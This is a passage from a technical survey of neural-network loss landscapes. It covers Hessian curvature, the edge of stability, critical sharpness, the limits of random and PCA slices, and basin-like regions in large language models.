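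Their explanation starts from noise, which they illustrate with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). Each SGD step uses one of two versions of this loss, with 100xy either added or subtracted. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the steep slope in x shrinks x by 10% per step, but the noise keeps pushing it away from zero. When y is 0.5, x typically stays about 0.01 from zero. The gradient at (0.01, 0.5) is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x. Yet x contributes only 0.05 to the total loss of 0.175 at that point, and the next few noisy steps will restore whatever the optimizer removes, so lasting progress has to come from moving y toward zero.

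The networks behaved the same way. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full data, the alignment vanished almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. Averaging a gradient over 50 batches would not remove the alignment, because the training noise has already moved the weights off the valley floor and the averaged gradient only measures that displacement more accurately.

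Later experiments support the split but show that the sharp part of an update matters for stability. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same result when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of each update separately. Scaling the flat part markedly affected training speed, while scaling the sharp part mainly affected stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained from the start without the sharp part often diverged at larger learning rates.

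This makes it plausible that the leading direction in the LLaMA-160M slices is sharper than a typical one, but the evidence has gaps. The experiments used the gradient of a whole classifier with a few classes, whereas the slices concern one matrix in a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Song and colleagues also found that momentum and Adam's rescaling make the updates less aligned with the sharp subspace. The alignment also depends on noise and step size, so it may weaken when the learning rate falls to 1% of its peak. If it does, the α-axis at step 10,000 could be a different kind of direction from the α-axis at step 4,000.

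Computing the Hessian-vector product H[D₁] is enough to check whether a slice's leading direction, D₁, is a Hessian eigenvector with positive curvature. The product gives the curvature along D₁ and the cosine similarity between D₁ and H[D₁], which is 1 only if D₁ is such an eigenvector.

### Smoother slices with larger Hessian eigenvalues

A comparison of Muon and Adam shows that a slice can look very different from what the Hessian at its centre would suggest. In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Stupariu and Manolache (2026) trained three networks, EGNN, DGCNN and PointNet, to recognise 3D objects from the ModelNet40 dataset, with each object represented as a cloud of points. Equivariant networks are built to respond consistently to certain changes in the input. EGNN, for example, does this for rotated objects without having to learn each orientation,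 while DGCNN and PointNet can handle points listed in any order.

For each network and optimizer, they chose the checkpoint whose accuracy was closest to the average of four runs. They plotted slices around it using Li and colleagues' method, and estimated the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues.

| Network | Appearance of the slices | Largest eigenvalue, Adam | Largest eigenvalue, Muon | Trace, Adam | Trace, Muon |
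|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | both regular | 27 | 129 | 402 | 1,473 |
| PointNet | Muon smoother | 33 | 714 | 483 | 7,362 |
| DGCNN | Muon smoother | 12 | 136 | 184 | 1,219 |

The EGNN slices for Muon and Adam looked alike, yet Muon's largest eigenvalue was nearly five times Adam's. For PointNet and DGCNN, Muon's smoother contours wrongly suggested lower curvature, when its largest eigenvalues were 22 and 11 times Adam's. Muon's sharper solutions also had better test accuracy in all three networks, with 82.1% against 76.9% for EGNN.

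Stupariu and Manolache conclude that smooth contours are not evidence of low curvature. Part of the mismatch may come from the scale of the weights, because they normalised the slice directions but not the Hessian. By the rescaling argument, if Muon's EGNN weights were about 2.2 times smaller than Adam's and the networks were otherwise equivalent, Muon's raw curvatures would be 4.75 times as large but its normalised slices would look the same. To explain the PointNet mismatch this way, Muon's weights would have to be 4.7 times smaller. Stupariu and Manolache measured how evenly the weights' singular values are spread but not how large the weights are, so their results don't rule this out.

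The plot's scale is another possible reason. The Hessian describes the loss very close to the checkpoint, whereas the contours show how the loss varies across the whole window. A narrow, steep-sided groove at the centre can fit between grid points, so the plot can look smooth even though the groove is there.

Wang and colleagues found that the curvature penalty per step is smaller for Muon than for Adam. They measured curvature along the optimizers' own steps, so the higher eigenvalues do not contradict their result. Each eigenvalue in the table comes from one checkpoint, so its variation between runs is unknown.

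### Measuring directional curvature

The three-loss formula behind the Qwen3-8B histogram works for any direction d of length one:

c ≈ [L(θ + εd) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − εd)] / ε².

The slope cancels because it contributes equal and opposite amounts to the two outer losses. If the loss has continuous second derivatives, the estimate equals the curvature at some point on the segment between the two outer points. A negative estimate therefore means that the surface bends downward somewhere on the segment, though not necessarily at the checkpoint.

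A small ε magnifies errors in the losses, while a large ε makes the estimate less local. With a curvature of 0.05, an error of 0.0005 in the numerator is four times the numerator's true value at ε = 0.05, one grid step of the LLaMA-160M slices. At ε = 1 the same error is only 1% of the true value, but the estimate then covers the whole window. If the loss contains a term qα⁴, the estimate is c + 2qε², where c is the true curvature. Measuring at both ε and ε/2 removes this error, because subtracting the first estimate from four times the second and dividing by three gives c. Fitting a parabola to many points also averages out some of the noise, as Böttcher and Wheeler did over the interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

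Automatic differentiation avoids ε altogether. The program computes the gradient g, takes its inner product with a fixed vector v, and differentiates the result:

∇(gᵀv) = Hv.

Computing the Hessian-vector product Hd takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient and never requires the full Hessian. Two such products, one for each axis, give A, B and C for a slice, while a full grid requires evaluating the loss at 1,681 points. If the software can't compute second derivatives, Hd is approximately the gradient at θ + εd minus the gradient at θ − εd, divided by 2ε.

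Repeated products with H also yield its extreme eigenvectors, which can serve as the axes. Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019), in *GradVis*, plotted the loss of a small image classifier along the eigenvectors with the two largest eigenvalues. Such a slice always reaches the upper bound on curvature, but it will usually miss negative curvature, so Böttcher and Wheeler chose one eigenvector from each end of the spectrum.

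### The stability limit and training at its edge

Curvature affects training because it limits the step size. The previous section gave the rule for a parabola, and it extends to a quadratic loss with many directions, ½Σλᵢxᵢ², where each xᵢ is the distance from the bottom along one eigenvector. The slope in that direction is λᵢxᵢ, so a step of gradient descent gives

xᵢ ← xᵢ − ηλᵢxᵢ = (1 − ηλᵢ)xᵢ.

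Every factor has to lie between −1 and 1, so the sharpest direction sets the limit:

λ_max < 2/η.

With η = 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the displacement from the bottom by −0.9, so the weights overshoot but the oscillation dies out. At 21 the factor is −1.1, and after ten steps the distance is 2.6 times as large. At a curvature of −2 the factor is 1.2, and the weights move away from the top of the dome, as they would at any learning rate.

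A quadratic model predicts that training diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, but neural networks usually keep training at the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers around that value and the loss falls unevenly.

The explanation lies in how curvature changes with position. Suppose the weights bounce between θ + au and θ − au, where u is the sharpest direction. The average of the gradients at those two points is approximately

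g + (a²/2)∇λ_max.

The slopes along u cause the bouncing but cancel out, leaving terms that include the gradient of the sharpness. As the bounces grow, the steps push the weights more strongly towards lower sharpness, and the bounces shrink again. Song and colleagues found that this motion also aligns the gradient with the sharp subspace, even when the gradient is computed on the full dataset. Here too, removing the sharp part of the updates did not hinder the decrease in loss.

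Because of the bouncing, one checkpoint may lie on one wall of a valley and the next on the other, so the slope along the sharp direction changes sign between steps. The slope also changes size, and the spike range can change with it while the curvature stays almost the same.

For other optimizers the limit itself is different. Kalra and colleagues proved that weight decay of strength γ lowers the limit for gradient descent to 2/η − γ. For AdamW it is

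(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is the momentum coefficient. At the usual 0.9, the second factor is 19. This limit applies to the Hessian after Adam has rescaled each weight, so one can't compare the ordinary sharpness of an AdamW checkpoint with 2/η.

Muon has no fixed limit on curvature. Consider a full-length Muon step without momentum, ηP, where P is the gradient with its singular values set to one. To second order it changes the loss by

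−ηΣσᵢ + ½η²⟨P, H[P]⟩.

If all directions have curvature λ, a Muon step lowers the loss as long as η is below 2/λ times the gradient's average singular value. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) derives a limit of this form with λ_max in place of λ. For the gradient with singular values 9 and 1 and a curvature of 20, Muon's limit is 0.5 and gradient descent's is 0.1. If the gradient shrinks a hundredfold, Muon's limit falls to 0.005, while gradient descent's stays at 0.1.

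In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied momentum-free Muon in language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. In one-dimensional gradient descent, when ηλ = 2, each step leaves the loss unchanged, each step exactly reverses the previous one, and the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. With Muon, these do not all happen together. In the 130-million and 1-billion-weight runs, the loss reached the point where a step leaves it unchanged, but consecutive steps were far from exact reversals. A measure of sharpness adapted to Muon's steps did settle near 2/η.

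A temporary rise in loss at the edge of stability need not be harmful. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate at saved checkpoints of the two smaller models, the loss could rise at first and still end lower after the learning rate decayed. They also describe other work from 2026 that found signs of the edge of stability were common, but not universal, in language models trained with SGD and Adam.

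### Critical sharpness in models with up to 7 billion weights

Critical sharpness, published in January 2026, uses the stability limit to measure curvature. It equals 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's next update, Δθ, raises the loss.

The search for η_c starts from a guess and doubles η while the loss stays below its value at the checkpoint, or halves η while the loss is above it, until it has a value on either side of η_c. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the crossing, until the ends differ by no more than about a sixteenth. The result becomes the starting guess for the next search, which keeps that search short.

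On a quadratic surface, the result is the curvature along the update divided by the slope:

critical sharpness = ΔθᵀHΔθ / Δθᵀg.

For gradient descent, Δθ is g, and the expression becomes an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient along the corresponding eigenvectors. This average cannot exceed the sharpness, and it equals the sharpness when the gradient lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

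With optimizers other than gradient descent, the slope does not cancel out of the critical sharpness. For the earlier parabola with h = 0.05 and an update of length one, lowering s from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the critical sharpness, h/s, from 0.5 to 50 and reduces the spike range from 0.2 to 0.026. The critical sharpness then suggests a much sharper surface and the spike range a much flatter one, although the curvature is the same. With gradient descent, whose update shrinks along with the slope, the critical sharpness is 0.05 for both values of s.

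Kalra and colleagues first compared the measures in small image classifiers. With full-data gradients, the sharpness rose steadily, but the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to 2/η. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start. This matches the alignment results. Without noise, the gradient aligns little with the sharp directions until training reaches the edge of stability, whereas with noise it starts to align with them much earlier.

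They then trained a GPT-style model with about 100 million weights using AdamW on FineWeb-Edu, the same data source as for the LLaMA-160M slices. Sharpness after Adam's rescaling fell as the learning rate warmed up, stayed near the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose as the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern, slightly below the limit. The learning rate had fallen a hundredfold by the last LLaMA-160M checkpoint, so a sharper surface there would be unsurprising, at least for AdamW.

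The largest test used public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Critical sharpness dropped early in pre-training, which covered 4 trillion tokens, then rose through the rest of it and through mid-training. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of the rise, so the rise may reflect the schedule as much as any independent trend in the surface. Kalra and colleagues did not have the original optimizer state, so they rebuilt Adam's running averages over 100 steps with the weights frozen. They also used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training. Both choices affect the absolute values but are less likely to have produced the long upward trend.

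The same search can use one dataset to compute the update and another to measure the loss. With an update computed mostly from mathematics text, critical sharpness on OLMo-2's pre-training data was about ten times as high as on the other evaluation tasks, so even a small step raised the pre-training loss. Adding pre-training data to the mixture lowered this sharpness. The sharpness curves for the different tasks crossed when pre-training data made up about 70% of the mixture, and this share allowed the largest step before the loss on any task increased.

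## Why a slice cannot establish a minimum

A plot that shows the loss rising on every side of a checkpoint does not establish that training has reached a minimum. The curvature bounds in the previous section put no limit on directions outside the plane, so the loss could still fall along one of them. How much a slice can leave out depends on how its directions were chosen.

### Minima, saddle points and flat regions

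A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is exactly zero. It is a local minimum if no point within some distance of it has a lower loss, and a saddle point if both higher and lower losses occur arbitrarily close to it. The eigenvalues of the Hessian usually distinguish the two. If all are positive, the point is a local minimum, and if some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point.

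When the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue at a critical point is exactly zero, second derivatives can't show whether the point is a minimum. Both x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ have eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin, but the first has a minimum there and the second a saddle. Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, call critical points with a zero eigenvalue degenerate. LLaMA networks have this problem because the loss is constant along the 3,072 rescalings of each feed-forward block described earlier. At a critical point, the Hessian would ordinarily have at least that many zero eigenvalues per block.

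A flat region is a connected set of weights over which the loss stays within a chosen tolerance of one value. It does not have to contain a critical point, because a gentle slope also counts as flat if the total drop is smaller than the tolerance.

A pre-training checkpoint is usually neither a minimum nor a saddle. Training normally stops after a planned number of tokens, while the loss is still falling, so the gradient is not zero. A short enough step against the gradient lowers the loss, whatever the curvatures are.

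In a slice along gradient singular directions, the centre cannot be a critical point of the loss on the batches that produced the gradient, because the slopes there are the gradient's singular values. A coarse grid can hide this slope. With a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 2, the lowest point lies at α = −0.005, a tenth of the way to the nearest grid point of the LLaMA-160M slices. The loss at that grid point is 0.002 higher than at the centre, so the plot would show a minimum at the centre.

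A slice can show that a checkpoint is not at a local minimum if the loss reliably slopes downhill from the centre. A lower loss near the edge of the window is not enough, because the definition concerns only the immediate surroundings. Proving that the checkpoint is at a minimum would require checking every direction, and a slice covers only two dimensions, while the down_proj matrix alone has 2,359,296.

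### Random directions show the average curvature

Many published slices use random directions, and for these one can calculate what curvature to expect. The curvature along a direction d of length one is, as before, a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N. If cᵢ are the coordinates of d along the eigenvectors, that average is

dᵀHd = Σλᵢcᵢ².

A random direction favours no eigenvector over another, so all the cᵢ² have the same expected value. Since they add up to one, that value is 1/N, and

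E[dᵀHd] = (λ₁ + … + λ_N) / N.

The expected curvature is the average eigenvalue. Suppose a network has 100 million weights, and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 while the rest are 0.00001. The large eigenvalues add up to 1,000, and so do the small ones, so the expected curvature is 2,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.00002. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, is 100, or five million times higher.

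Drawing more random directions hardly helps, because about 95% of them have curvatures between 0.000013 and 0.000031. If one of the small eigenvalues were changed to −1, moving the weights a distance of 1 along its eigenvector would lower the loss by 0.5 on a quadratic surface, but the average eigenvalue would change by only 0.00000001.

Random slices show visible bowls despite these tiny curvatures because their directions are long. With filter normalisation, a direction is about as long as the weight vector. If the 100 million weights have a typical size of 0.02, that length is 200, and a curvature of 0.00002 becomes 0.00002 × 200² = 0.8 on the plot.

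A random slice hides the gradient in the same way. The typical slope along a random unit direction is the length of the gradient divided by √N, here a ten-thousandth of it. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Li and Zhan, 2024) compares 100 random directions with the negative gradient at checkpoints of several image classifiers. The angles were all within about a quarter of a degree of 90°. Moving along the best-aligned direction barely lowered the loss, even at ten times the distance moved along the negative gradient.

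A 32-layer ResNet trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data) appeared to be at the bottom of a basin along random directions, but its loss still decreased along the negative gradient.

Step size matters here too. If the entries of a random direction have variance σ² and the weights move by t times that direction, the average change in loss is approximately

½t²σ²(λ₁ + … + λ_N).

Averaged over random directions, the slope adds nothing to the change in loss, because it is as likely to be uphill as downhill. Along any single direction, the slope's contribution grows in proportion to the step size t, while the curvature's grows with t². In simulations by Li, Li and Zhan, the changes in loss were centred on zero at t = 0.001 and almost all positive at t = 0.01. In a plot with 41 points from −1 to 1, the first step from the centre is 0.05, where the curvature term already dominates.

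### A saddle point that 0.5% of random planes revealed

To test how often a random slice recognises a saddle, Böttcher and Wheeler used a loss whose Hessian they could write down:

L = ½z(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀₀² − y₁² − … − y₈₀₀²).

At the point where z = 1 and all the other variables are zero, the gradient is zero. The Hessian there has 1,000 eigenvalues of +1, 800 of −1 and one of 0, so the point is plainly a saddle. (The 2022 paper prints the Hessian with 900 negative eigenvalues, but the loss function gives 800, as in the corrected formula of the 2024 chapter.)

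The two principal curvatures of a slice are the eigenvalues of its 2 by 2 Hessian. In 10,000 slices, each along a random pair of directions, these curvatures had opposite signs only about 0.5% of the time. Nearly all the other slices showed a minimum.

A rough formula explains the result. For p eigenvalues of +1 and q of −1, treating the entries of the slice's Hessian as normally distributed gives the share of random planes that show a saddle as

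0.71 × exp(−(p − q)² / (4(p + q))).

With p = 1,000 and q = 800, the chance that a random plane shows the saddle is about 0.3%, close to the simulated value. When p and q are equal, the chance is 71%, so 29% of planes would miss the saddle. Böttcher and Wheeler found that about 30% did.

In high dimensions, a small surplus of positive curvature can hide a great deal of negative curvature. Suppose that 50.05% of 100 million eigenvalues are +1 and the rest are −1. The loss bends downward along almost half of the eigenvectors, yet by the formula only about one random plane in 100 billion would show a saddle. Real eigenvalues differ in size, and a few large ones can make the normal approximation poor.

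Random slices can also make a curved surface look flat. In a second example, a saddle with 500 positive and 500 negative eigenvalues, the 2 by 2 Hessian averaged over many planes approaches zero, as it would on a flat surface. Averaging the two principal curvatures separately gives one positive and one negative value, which reveals the saddle. Because positive and negative curvature can cancel, Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using the flatness of a random slice to judge how well a network will do on new data.

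They found the same problem in trained networks. Besides ResNet-56, discussed in the previous section, they examined DenseNet-121, an image classifier with about 7 million weights. Its smallest and largest eigenvalues were −109.1 and 1,937.5, but the centre looked like a minimum in random slices. At a distance of about 0.2 along the negative eigenvector, the training loss was less than a tenth of its value at the centre. The loss on test images was high there, so the network with those weights was no better as a classifier.

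For two small networks trained to reproduce a curve, the lowest training losses in slices along Hessian eigenvectors were more than 9% and 26% below the lowest in random slices. The test losses at those points were about 1% and 6% lower.

### Eigenvalue maps of convex-looking regions

Li and colleagues checked whether their filter-normalised plots, which use random directions, hid important negative curvature. At every point of their slices, they computed the lowest and highest eigenvalues of the full Hessian and mapped the ratio |λ_min / λ_max|. Regions that looked convex had low ratios. Over a large area of a DenseNet plot, the negative eigenvalues were less than 1% as large as the positive ones. Jagged regions had much stronger negative curvature. They concluded that the plots had not missed any major non-convex features.

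This is a good reply to the artificial saddle, where the ratio is 100%. It also fits some later measurements. Böttcher and Wheeler's eigenvalues give a ratio of 0.3% for ResNet-56, but 5.6% for DenseNet-121.

Even at a ratio of 0.3%, a negative eigenvalue means that the point is not a minimum, though the loss may have little room to fall. Böttcher and Wheeler give the training loss of ResNet-56 as 0.00092, and this kind of loss can't go below zero. If the curvature of −16.4 stayed constant, the loss would reach zero after a distance of about 0.011. The downward bend must therefore weaken within about that distance, and it can't lower the loss by more than 0.00092.

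The ratio in these maps compares only the two extreme eigenvalues, so it does not show how many eigenvalues are negative. The mapped networks were image classifiers that had trained for 300 epochs, and negative curvature seems to be stronger earlier in training. Li, Li and Zhan found that the lowest eigenvalue moved closer to zero as training went on. In their two smaller networks, the loss fell visibly on both sides of the checkpoint along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues after 10 or 50 epochs, and this effect faded later. A language model partway through pre-training may be more like those earlier checkpoints than the 300-epoch networks.

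They also questioned the jagged plots. When they trained the 110-layer network without skip connections on CIFAR-10, it reached 10.09% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, so such a plot is centred on a network that has hardly learned anything. In a 56-layer version that did train properly, the jagged parts lay almost entirely at losses higher than guessing would give.

The evidence in the eigenvalue maps comes from the full Hessian, not the slices, so computing the lowest eigenvalue is enough to tell whether a checkpoint has negative curvature, and no plot is needed. Böttcher and Wheeler compute it with two searches that need only Hessian-vector products. The first finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. The second subtracts that value from all the eigenvalues and searches again. For the three-weight loss from the first section, with eigenvalues 20, 2 and −2, the first search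 finds 20. Subtracting it leaves 0, −18 and −22, so the second search finds −22, and adding 20 back gives −2.

### The disagreement over "weighted averages"

Li and colleagues justified their reading of random slices by stating that the principal curvatures of such a slice are "weighted averages" of those of the full surface, with weights that are chi-square random variables (squares of normally distributed numbers, or sums of such squares). Böttcher and Wheeler objected that the slice's curvatures are weighted averages of the Hessian's entries, not of its eigenvalues, which are the solutions of a polynomial equation of degree N. They repeated the objection in 2024.

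A two-weight example shows that the curvature along a direction d can be computed from either the Hessian's entries or its eigenvalues. The Hessian with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) has eigenvalues 1 and −1, with eigenvectors along the two diagonals. For d = (0.8, 0.6), the entries give a curvature of 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. In axes along the eigenvectors, the squared coordinates of d are 0.98 and 0.02, so the eigenvalues give 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96. The two results agree even though finding the eigenvalues requires solving a polynomial.

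The same rotation works in any number of dimensions. If the entries of a direction η are independent standard normal numbers, so are its coordinates aᵢ along the eigenvectors. The curvature along η is Σλᵢaᵢ², a sum of the eigenvalues λᵢ with chi-square weights aᵢ². Dividing by the squared length of η makes the weights add up to one. Li and colleagues are therefore right about the curvature along either axis.

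The principal curvatures take one more step. The direction of highest curvature within the slice is a mixture of the two axes, η cos φ + δ sin φ. If bᵢ are the coordinates of δ, the curvature along this mixture is

Σλᵢ(aᵢ cos φ + bᵢ sin φ)².

The weights are still squares, so dividing by the squared length still gives a weighted average of the eigenvalues. But the angle φ is now chosen to maximize the curvature, so it depends on the eigenvalues. This shifts some weight towards the larger eigenvalues, and the weights no longer follow a plain chi-square distribution. In the example with 500 eigenvalues of each sign, on average about 52% of the weight in the higher principal curvature falls on the positive ones.

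So Li and colleagues' term "weighted averages" is correct for the principal curvatures too, and only their description of the weights needs correcting. Despite this dispute, both papers accept that a convex-looking random slice shows only that positive curvature outweighs negative curvature on average.

### Planes chosen for the picture they show

Random planes can miss features of the loss surface, and a search through many planes can turn up a picture that is not at all typical of it.

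Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, searched for planes in which the loss formed a picture of their choice. They defined each plane by a starting point and two perpendicular axes of equal length, each a set of weights. Each pixel of a black-and-white picture, usually 50 by 50, corresponded to one point in the plane. They then adjusted the starting point and both axes to lower the loss at the black pixels and raise it at the white ones.

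In the loss surfaces of small image classifiers, the researchers found every reasonably sized picture they tried. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs, the pictures looked almost the same on test data as on training data, so held-out data can't reveal that someone chose a plane for the picture it shows. Random pixel patterns were harder to produce in networks with batch normalisation. The researchers took this as evidence that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother.

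*A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2019) proves that the loss surface of a large enough network contains two-dimensional slices that match any smooth pattern as closely as desired, apart from a constant offset. Its first construction sets all the weights of the first layer to zero, so that the input has no effect, and uses two of that layer's biases as the coordinates α and β. Within the slice, the network's output then depends only on α and β. Because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, the later layers can be chosen so that the loss follows the desired pattern.

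A network that ignores its input is useless, so a second construction keeps most of the first layer processing the input. Let T(α, β) be the height of the pattern, with a minimum of zero. For a squared-error loss, the later layers should output the correct answer plus √T(α, β). The loss is then T(α, β) for every example, and the network answers correctly at the pattern's lowest point. A plane can therefore show almost any pattern and still contain a point whose loss is as close as desired to the lowest possible. The proof assumes that the first layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that one can recover the output from the loss.

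Both results depend on choosing the starting point as well as the directions, so they don't show that an arbitrary picture can be found around a given checkpoint. When the centre is fixed, the eigenvalues of the Hessian limit how the surface can curve nearby. Searches also seem to be less successful. Li, Li and Zhan kept a checkpoint fixed and trained a direction to minimize the average loss along it. After 200 epochs, they could hardly find any direction in which the loss fell on both sides. A search for lines with several separate dips nearly succeeded in one network under some settings, but failed in a simpler one.

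The results still give reason to be wary of planes that someone chose after seeing the plots. The down_proj matrix has 768 singular directions, so there are 294,528 possible pairs of axes. Looking through many of these and publishing the most striking one would be a crude version of the same search. Long and colleagues limit this freedom by using the same matrix and the same two positions in the spectrum at all six checkpoints of both runs. But they chose only one matrix, and slices of other layers would show how much depends on that choice.

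Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that a network trained to produce a particular loss shape on low-dimensional sections could do so without changing how it processes its inputs.

### Basins in language models along typical and worst-case directions

The gap between typical and extreme directions also appears in large language models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them at each point on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Along random directions, the scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. This flat region, or basin, was wider in larger models and widened during pre-training.

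Gradient steps were used to search for worst-case directions, meaning the moves of a given length that did the most damage. There was no basin along these directions, as every score had already collapsed at the smallest displacement plotted.

They also tested how common the safe directions are. For Qwen2.5-7B and the safety test, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions cause no loss of score when each weight moves by about 0.01. Such a test needs few directions. If 10% of directions were harmful, the chance of drawing 44 in a row without hitting one would be just under 1%, regardless of the model's size. The result holds for most directions, but it can't rule out rare harmful ones, and the worst-case search found them.

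Chen and colleagues also use the behaviour along random directions to derive a guarantee for all directions, which covers the safety score averaged over random changes to the weights. If that average is 0.9 when the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.003, it stays above 0.5 after any further change to the weights shorter than about 0.0038. In a model with 7 billion weights, the random changes themselves are about 250 long, some 65,000 times that distance. The bound is loose, and the true safe distance may be greater, but a wide basin along random directions guarantees very little about the worst directions.

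These basins are also not basins of the training loss. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, so the score can stay constant while the model becomes less certain. If the probability of a correct one-word answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score does not change because that answer is still the most likely one, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. When Chen and colleagues used tests based on probabilities, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring does not fully explain the basins, because models inside the basin often worded their answers differently and still reached the correct result.

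A checkpoint is not a minimum if the loss falls in any direction from it. Random sampling misses rare directions of descent as easily as it misses rare steep rises, whereas training finds descents by following the gradient. A steep rise in the worst-case direction doesn't rule out a minimum, because the loss can rise arbitrarily steeply around one.

A model's scores can change quite differently along directions produced by training than along random ones. Chen and colleagues plotted the scores of Qwen2.5-7B along the line towards each of three fine-tuned versions. The plot towards an official version, trained on data similar to the original data, looked like one along a random direction. The basin was narrower towards a version trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The safety score collapsed quickly towards a version trained for only ten steps on harmful requests, while the other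 scores held up.

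## Slices and lines along the training path

A slice around one checkpoint shows the loss near it, but not the route training took before or after it. To plot that route, one has to choose the slice's directions using several checkpoints from the same run.

### Why random planes miss the path

When Li and colleagues projected the path of an SGD run onto two random directions, almost none of the motion was visible. The points spread out only at very high magnification, and the path then looked like aimless wandering.

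In N dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about √(2/(πN)). For a network with 100 million weights, that is about 0.00008. If training moves the weights 100 units in a straight line, they typically move only about 0.008 units along a random axis.

Replacing one random axis with the line from the first weights to the last makes the path look almost perfectly straight, because the remaining random axis shows almost none of the path's sideways movement.

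### Planes from principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the plane that captures as much of the movement as possible. Let θ₁, …, θₙ be the saved checkpoints and θ̄ their average. The first component is the unit direction e that maximizes

Σₜ ((θₜ − θ̄) · e)².

The second component maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to the first. Dividing each sum by the total squared distance of the checkpoints from θ̄ gives the share of the variation that its component explains.

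*Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual shortcut for finding the first principal component, which is to compute the inner products between all pairs of centred checkpoints. For five checkpoints, these form a 5 by 5 matrix, and its leading eigenvector gives the coefficients for combining the checkpoints into the first component. This avoids building a matrix with one row per weight.

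Li and colleagues applied PCA to the training paths of VGG-9, the image classifier from their weight-decay experiment, and drew the loss contours in the resulting plane, which captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the paths. Early in training, the paths ran roughly at right angles to the contours, as they would if the optimizer followed the gradient. Later, in the runs with small batches and weight decay, the paths turned almost parallel to the contours and circled the solution. When the learning rate dropped, they bent sharply inwards.

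The contours in such a plot give the loss in the plane, but the checkpoints usually lie outside it, and the dots show only their projections onto it. The contour value at a dot can therefore differ from the checkpoint's actual loss. If a checkpoint is 0.5 away from the plane in a direction with curvature 10, that displacement alone can add 1.25 to its loss, which the contour value doesn't include.

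### Random walks also look low-dimensional

Li and colleagues concluded that the paths lie in a very low-dimensional space. However, a path with no preferred direction gives similar percentages, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. For a long random walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k explains a share of

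6 / (π²k²).

The first component of a random walk explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, so a plane captures 76% of pure noise. The figure is higher if one measures the path from its last point, as Li and colleagues did, and does not also subtract the average. The first two components then explain 81% and 9%, or 90% together, which is the top of the range Li and colleagues reported.

This happens because independent steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. After m steps, the squared distance from the starting point is therefore almost exactly m times the squared length of one step. The distance between two points on the path grows with the number of steps between them, so it is largest between the start and the end.

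The shape of the projected path is just as predictable. After t of n steps, the first coordinate is proportional to c = cos(πt/n) and the second to ½cos(2πt/n), which equals c² − ½. The noise therefore traces a parabola, which could easily be mistaken for an optimizer steering around a hill. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projected path matched the predicted curve very closely.

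They also analysed real training, using 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end of a 150,000-step ResNet-50 run. The shares resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component's share was larger than expected, particularly at the end. This pattern is characteristic of a random walk with drift, in which the weights wander but also move steadily in one direction.

A share well below 76% can also be informative. In a bowl, the pull towards the bottom eventually balances the noise, and the weights keep moving at a roughly constant distance from the bottom. Their variation then spreads over many components. The weights may have been in this state for part of the runs in which Li and colleagues found only 40% of the variation in two dimensions.

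PCA also favours flat directions. If the curvature is λ and the learning rate is η, noise of a given size spreads the weights until their variance is proportional to 1/(ηλ(2 − ηλ)). This expression is 1 for ηλ = 1 and about 500 for ηλ = 0.001. Most of the variation is along the flat direction, so PCA selects it and leaves out the steep one. A PCA plane can therefore show the loss changing gently even when it rises steeply in directions outside the plane.

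### The river-valley account of learning-rate decay

Steep walls matter because of the unusual way the loss behaves under the popular warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. During the constant phase, the loss stays higher than under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout. In the final phase, the loss drops sharply and often ends up lower than under the cosine schedule.

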